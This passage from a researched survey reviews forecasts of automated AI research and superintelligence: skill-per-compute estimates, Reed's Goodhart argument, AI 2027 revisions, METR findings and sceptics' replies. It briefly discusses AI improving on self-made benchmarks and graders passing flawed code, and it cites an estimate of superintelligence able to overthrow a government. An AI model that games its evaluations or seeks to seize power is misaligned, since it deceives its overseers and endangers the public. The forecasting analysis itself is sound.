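Greenblatt assumes that AI starts about 1 SD below the best people in fields other than AI research, so it would end about 6 SDs above them. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so AI would be further above the best person than the best person is above the median. He doubts that human brains could vary that much, however many people there were.

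The 1.2 comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, and its lead ranged from 0.5 SDs on the main American college entrance test to 1.9 SDs on a calculus exam. Each of OpenAI's first few reasoning models scored about 1 SD higher than the one before in programming and mathematics contests. Other evidence gives higher numbers. For example, people with larger brains score slightly better on intelligence tests, and extending that trend to a brain ten times the size gives about 6 SDs. Greenblatt gives this other evidence less weight and says his estimate has huge error bars.

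Those error bars decide the answer. The next table keeps his starting point but varies the skill that each tenfold gain brings. It shows how many SDs AI would end up above the best person in a field other than AI research:

| Skill per tenfold gain | After 3 gains | After 6 gains | After 10 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SDs | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.2 SDs | 2.6 | 6.2 | 11 |
| 3 SDs | 8 | 17 | 29 |

The top left corner represents AI somewhat better than experts, while the bottom right is so far outside human experience that the number there hardly means anything. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of research progress improves performance at a real job, so the same research speed-up could lead to either outcome.

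We can check this translation of compute into skill against the recent past. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best models of November 2026, effective compute grew several thousandfold if the pace was tenfold a year. At 1.2 SDs per factor of ten, this should have added about 4.4 SDs of skill, enough to lift an average member of a profession of two million into its top dozen or so. In mathematics, where AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, that estimate seems about right or even too low. But in Epoch AI's trials of its own staff's everyday work, no model yet meets the standard for an employee.

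One reason for the difference is that an estimate of effective compute is only as general as the tests behind it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and finds a gain of about tenfold for early reasoning models. That figure comes from science and mathematics questions, so it doesn't show how much learning to reason helped with other work, such as running a hospital.

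More skill can also stop helping beyond some point. Greenblatt thinks the best AI researchers get much more out of their compute than average ones, so further gains in skill should keep helping AI research for at least a while, but that extra skill may help much less in other fields. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and that some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict.

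### Fields that AI can't practise in a data centre

Greenblatt's method assumes that skills rise more or less together. Reed disagrees, arguing that AI gets good at whatever it can practise. AI companies build practice environments for reinforcement learning one at a time, and Reed cites an account by Mechanize in which an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single weakness in a model. Companies would have little reason to pay for this if general ability were about to appear on its own. Patel (2025) similarly argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models were close to learning as people do, companies wouldn't have to train them separately to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet.

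According to Reed, the data an AI would need to practice most jobs doesn't exist. The internet is full of finished code, which is what programmers produce. It is also full of advice on negotiating and managing companies, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed gives the example of Claude, which writes fluent strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

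Reed doesn't expect more efficient learning to solve the problem, because even a system that learns a thousand times more from each example learns nothing when it has no examples.

Simulated practice may also reward the wrong thing. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders approve on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems, even though programming is unusually easy to grade. An AI system in a sealed data centre could check whether its successor had become better at winning elections only by scoring it on a test the system had made up.

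Reed's title, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Reed's scenario, AI improves rapidly on its own benchmarks and seems to be approaching superintelligence, but the gains don't carry over to the real world.

Some information also can't be in the data centre because it doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until they see it, and a rival's plans depend on what everyone else does. Reed takes this argument from the economists Mises and Hayek, who used it against central planning. It applies to business, politics and war more than to biology, since cells don't change their behaviour in response to what competing companies do.

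Slow feedback is the problem in biology. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, companies get around these limits with reinforcement learning, but this would be much slower in medicine. If a test of some code takes a minute and a clinical trial takes two years, an AI system could learn from about a million rounds of code tests during one trial. It could run many trials at once if it had enough patients, but it would still have to wait two years for the results of one round before using them to design the next.

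The mathematical proofs of 2026 aren't evidence against Reed's view, because mathematics is one of the few fields in which AI can work using only computers.

### How much of Reed's argument survives

Reed's argument is strongest when applied to a data centre cut off from the outside world, but no leading AI company works that way. These companies already sell their models to customers, and they can buy data, hire experts or pay a laboratory to run experiments. Reed accepts all this, and suggests that companies may enter one industry after another to get the data they need. Companies can also practise some office work in-house, including parts of law, marketing and communications. So the argument is mainly about speed. Superintelligence in medicine or management would still arrive, but only as fast as laboratory work and customer use allowed, which might mean years.

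The process could also be faster than Reed expects. In a June 2025 essay, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes what might happen if AI learned on the job, as people do. Copies would work throughout the economy, each learning from its own work. If they could pool what they learned, as Epoch AI suggests, a single system could gain more experience in a month than a person does in a career. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and it wouldn't require AI to speed up its own research. It would still have limits, since the ten-thousandth copy in the same kind of job would probably learn much less than the first.

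Artificial researchers might discover how to build such a learner. Reed doubts it, because the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. This seems too pessimistic. A company could hide hundreds of subjects from a model during training, such as a programming language, a branch of chemistry or a family of games, then measure how quickly the model learned each one. These tests wouldn't show how well the model would learn to run a company, but people's ability to learn new jobs didn't come from practising those jobs either.

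People are also evidence against a strict version of the practice argument. A good physicist can move into biology and be useful within a year or two, because experimental design, statistics and a habit of doubting one's own results help in both fields. An AI system that was outstanding at AI research would have these skills and would also have read most of the biology literature. But the physicist still needs that year or two in the laboratory, and the agents that did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations had trouble with research judgement even within AI.

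A reader of Reed's essay suggests that models may start to generalise suddenly once they have had enough varied training. Researchers have seen such jumps in small networks and call them grokking. Nobody knows whether there is a threshold for general learning, or where it would be.

### Whether present methods could end short of general intelligence

A company could also automate all of its AI research and perfect the wrong kind of machine. The forum essay *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* calls this the "sleepwalking Singularity", in which language models lack some basic ability that people have, and more training never supplies it. They respond to a mixture of similar problems from their training instead of the problem they were given. The essay's evidence is that models kept failing at trick questions that take a person a minute or two, such as riddles with one detail changed. Later models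 tended not to repeat a particular failure, but they made others of the same kind, even as METR's time horizon grew.

Such a machine might still be able to improve itself. Much of the research on language models consists of combining known techniques and checking whether a score goes up. If an agent gets stuck or pursues a silly idea, the score doesn't improve, and the system discards that attempt and starts another. The machine could quickly make every improvement of this kind and then stop, because it couldn't find the missing ability this way.

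The essay imagines a very strange system. It would have a 50% chance of completing any familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, but it would still make mistakes in simple subtraction and never have a new idea. By most definitions that isn't superintelligence, though it could be extremely useful or extremely dangerous.

The essay was written before the proofs of autumn 2026, and its author expected AI to do mathematics by recalling obscure theorems and tricks rather than by inventing anything. Specialists have since described new ideas in both the Riemann proof and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so it is now harder to believe that AI cannot innovate at all. The weaker claim that today's models lack something important is still reasonable, given their poor judgement in open-ended research.

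If a new method is needed, the delay may not be long. Astral Codex Ten estimates it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for when we have no better information. If something last happened *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years for the next one is

$$\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The Transformer was nine years old when Scott Alexander wrote his post in May 2026. By this rule, there is a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so there is a 25% chance of an idea as big as that within about five years and a 50% chance within sixteen.

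This forecast is very crude and depends on which breakthroughs we count. Alexander expects a shorter wait, partly because artificial researchers will join the search for new methods. If they made it ten times faster, the three to nine years would shrink to between four and eleven months. Companies could then use the new method on the chips they already had.

The artificial researchers wouldn't need to have the idea themselves. A defender of the sleepwalking view can fairly object that they would be worst at this kind of search, but human researchers would still be there, with machines that could test a strange proposal in hours and prove any theorem they needed. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes one way this could work. Somebody proposes a mathematical theory of a field that doesn't have one, AI checks whether the expected theorems follow, and they try again until something fits. The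 essay calls ten years an implausibly long wait for a better method, even without much help from AI.

### Between somewhat better and wild

The arguments allow quite different outcomes in the first years after full automation and in the longer run:

| If this is right | In the first few years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains numbers and speed, but not ability | Millions of fast experts, which could count as superintelligence on problems that divide well | Much the same, with more copies |
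| Software has little room left, or efficiency adds little skill | AI somewhat better than the best people | Slow gains from better chips |
| Software has six or more orders of magnitude left, and each adds about 1 SD of skill in every field | Wild superintelligence | Limits from physics and from experiments |
| Most fields need practice in the real world | AI far beyond people in coding, mathematics and much of AI research, but not in management or medicine | Wild superintelligence, one field at a time |
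| Present methods lack a basic ability | A very fast and powerful system with strange gaps | Depends on when somebody finds the missing method |

The first row is the hardest to believe. Every recent generation of models has been both better and cheaper, and it would be odd if that stopped just when AI took over the research. The second row would require some bad luck, since a company would have to reach full automation when software was already close to its limit, or find that further efficiency gains added little skill.

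The evidence so far fits the fourth row best. AI has advanced much further in work that a computer can check than in work that takes judgement or contact with the world. An AI with such uneven abilities could be wildly superhuman at proving theorems and writing software but still unable to replace a hospital's managers. Whether that gap would then take months or decades to close depends mostly on whether AI learns to pick up new jobs from little experience. Even large gains on today's benchmarks would not guarantee that.

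## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most people who have made numerical forecasts expect AI to take over AI research eventually, but their dates range from next year to the 2030s or later. They agree much less about what would happen afterwards.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025, before the progress of 2026. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 questions, including how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, which milestones would give early warning, and whether companies would keep such systems to themselves.

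Twenty participants counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 were sceptical about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of limited compute.

Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One former company researcher said that insiders remember the objections people raised two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". A PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

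Company staff may know more, since they use models that outsiders haven't seen. But participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. The interviews don't show how much each of these factors matters.

Field and colleagues recruited seven participants through publications on the subject and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the results also aren't a poll. One person defined the themes, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

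### When AI might take over the research

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark gives a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He doesn't expect this in 2026, and thinks it might happen first with a small model, because leading models cost far more and take a lot of people's hard work. He is confident that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of the engineering, but is much less sure about the research.

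Ryan Greenblatt is more cautious. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double his previous figure. He warned that his guesses were unstable.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. We can infer from this target what the company will spend money on, but not how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI has also said that it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

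Other forecasts are later. METR's deliberately conservative model has a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040, though Erdil may well mean the whole economy and not just AI research.

### What might follow

Davidson and Houlden's estimates, published by Forethought in August 2025, start from the day a company fully automates its AI research:

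| Progress at the recent pace | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that the company gets no more chips and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. Recent progress came from both hardware and software, so software alone would have to match their combined pace. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach. The percentages come from a simulation, but many of its inputs are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers.

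Greenblatt has estimated a roughly 50% chance that a software-only singularity is feasible. He uses the term for software gains that raise effective compute more than 500-fold above its existing trend, or about five years' worth of algorithmic progress. His April 2026 revision addressed the separate question of when research would be automated.

To get the chance that both steps happen, we have to multiply. Combining Clark's 60% with Davidson and Houlden's 60% gives

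$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

or a 36% chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 and then get three years of progress in one. Starting from Greenblatt's 30% gives 18%. For ten years of progress in one, the figures are 12% and 6%. This is crude, because the forecasters define automation differently and the second chance may depend on when the first step happens. Still, someone can think automation by 2028 more likely than not and consistently bet against an explosion soon after it.

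Some forecasters answer both questions at once. In their November 2026 debate, Erdil gave a probability of about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo over 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Their estimates are closer than their reputations suggest. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback, expects even faster progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development.

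### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of one another in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, which is possible because most of a forecast's probability can fall after its most likely year. Many readers nevertheless took the scenario as a prediction that it would all happen in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

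Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland first moved their forecasts later, then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than the two had expected.

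By August the team had a new method, which it described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It starts from how much AI speeds up coding, subtracts 1 (since a speed-up of 1 means no help at all), and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's inputs were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

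$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which points to spring 2028. The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Speed-up of coding in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | spring 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | late 2027 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up, and Anthropic's staff surveys imply 3.6 months. Reasonable readings of today's evidence therefore differ by more than two years, even without any disagreement about the future.

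Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the biggest revision in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

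METR's assessment of Anthropic did the most to change their minds. They infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, the factor is 1.8 if the causes add and $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ if they multiply.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

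In that same August update, the team had judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The shift from behind schedule to five months ahead in a single autumn was mostly a change in the team's estimate, prompted by one report about one company, with much of the evidence redacted. METR's own range is wide, and a later report could lead the team to move the dates back just as abruptly. Lifland and colleagues also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

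In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the revision goes in the right direction but somewhat too far. He gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### What the sceptics expect

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up AI research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expected at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. By September, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were quickly raising their expectations, which Lambert (2026) attributed partly to culture in *Where I stand on RSI*. In his view, people who were already anxious about AI now work alongside thousands of busy agents, in a city where everyone around them is anxious too. That might well lead them to overestimate the pace of progress, but it isn't evidence about the pace itself. Introducing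 a conversation with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) stresses how uncertain they both are about where things are heading.

Arvind Narayanan, who worked with Sayash Kapoor on the shadow evaluations in which agents' papers failed, objects to the whole chain of reasoning. When Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development, Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, even if AI eventually does all the rest. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

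Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone gets ideas from similar models. METR's finding counts against this for now, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how busy its staff are. But METR relied on tests, and Narayanan worries that real progress becomes clear only in hindsight. He doesn't base his argument on the poor judgement that agents showed in the shadow evaluations, because that might soon improve.

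Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, but he has since grown less comfortable with that position and thinks superintelligence in 2027 unlikely. He now considers extra compute for experiments a likely cause of some of the acceleration. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he also argues that the findings are evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think that AI will run short of data from other fields, and a faster pace at Anthropic doesn't change that reasoning. This is the best short reply to the November revisions, though it shows only that the new evidence doesn't bear on how long the step from automated AI research to superintelligence will take, not that the step will be slow.

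Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's time horizon are 33 times those AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the forecasts by only 20 months if its horizon doubled every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure is growing more slowly than that and the gap is widening. Staff give AI messier work than METR's tests do, so the two figures measure different things. The internal figure is probably the better guide to when AI could replace those staff.

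### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's test performance have often been too low. One company researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that reaching a 40-hour time horizon might take five more doublings, at about four months each. On that path, AI would have reached about five hours by April 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast looked too low within weeks. Her median for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20% chance that it would be under 15. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, up from 5 for the previous best model.

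In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation before 2028 because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress he had thought possible. About eight months later, he nearly doubled his estimate for the end of 2028.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have more often been too high. *AI 2027* predicted that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026, which the authors now count as a miss. They also expected the public to care about AI more than surveys suggest it does, and they call this their biggest error. Lambert recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. Narayanan says the software engineers who were predicted to become obsolete are still working.

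Kokotajlo has the best long-range record of this group. Scott Alexander wrote in 2025 that a reader who didn't check the date could mistake Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed.

The sceptics' record is mixed too. In his 2025 essay for Interconnects, Lambert predicted that people and AI would do research together for the next few years, and so far he has been right. He also predicted that progress would not obviously accelerate, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic. Mathematicians would now dispute his prediction that AI wouldn't be intelligent enough to cause "seismic shifts" in any domain. Narayanan's claims are harder to check because he attaches few numbers or dates to them.

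In its boldest forecast, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction testable and judged it unlikely to come true. Anthropic's definition requires top-expert ability across most fields, and AI's failures at Epoch AI's everyday office work suggest that powerful AI probably won't arrive by then.

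This track record covers only the first question, whether AI will match human AI researchers. Nobody has a track record on what happens after AI research is fully automated, because that hasn't happened. Having been right about coding agents is weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about what follows full automation.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Clark's milestone is an AI that could plausibly build its successor. Lifland and colleagues' superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, because a company would have to prefer the AI working without people to the world's best human research team working without AI. Their later milestone covers virtually every task that experts do. An AI could reach the first of these milestones years before the last.

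Davidson's estimates can seem to conflict because they are for different rates of progress. He gives a roughly 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, and a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which requires about five years of progress in one.

Conditions matter as much as definitions. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and Christiano's one in three also assumes that nobody slows down. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% on that assumption, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule the outcome out. The actual chance is then

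$$0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$$

Companies and governments were openly discussing a slowdown in late 2026, so this isn't a technicality.

Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about self-improvement or superintelligence combines a direction with a speed. Two people who agree that AI will do most AI research can still give very different probabilities, just because one of them has a deadline in mind.

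### Interests and shared sources

Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if investors think it is close to a breakthrough. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share listing, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment. A finding of dramatic acceleration also brings Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, so the company has reasons both to want such a finding and to avoid it.

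Forecasters outside the companies have commitments too. Lifland and colleagues want frontier development paused or slowed, and early dates make that case more urgent. Lambert has worked on open models and complains that earlier safety debates made them look suspect. These commitments don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine the argument behind a forecast and not just the number.

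The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt when he chooses his inputs, and both Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Greenblatt's analysis of Anthropic's prediction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030 and cites METR's report as evidence. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay. His change of mind therefore adds less to the other forecasters' case than it would if he had reached it independently.
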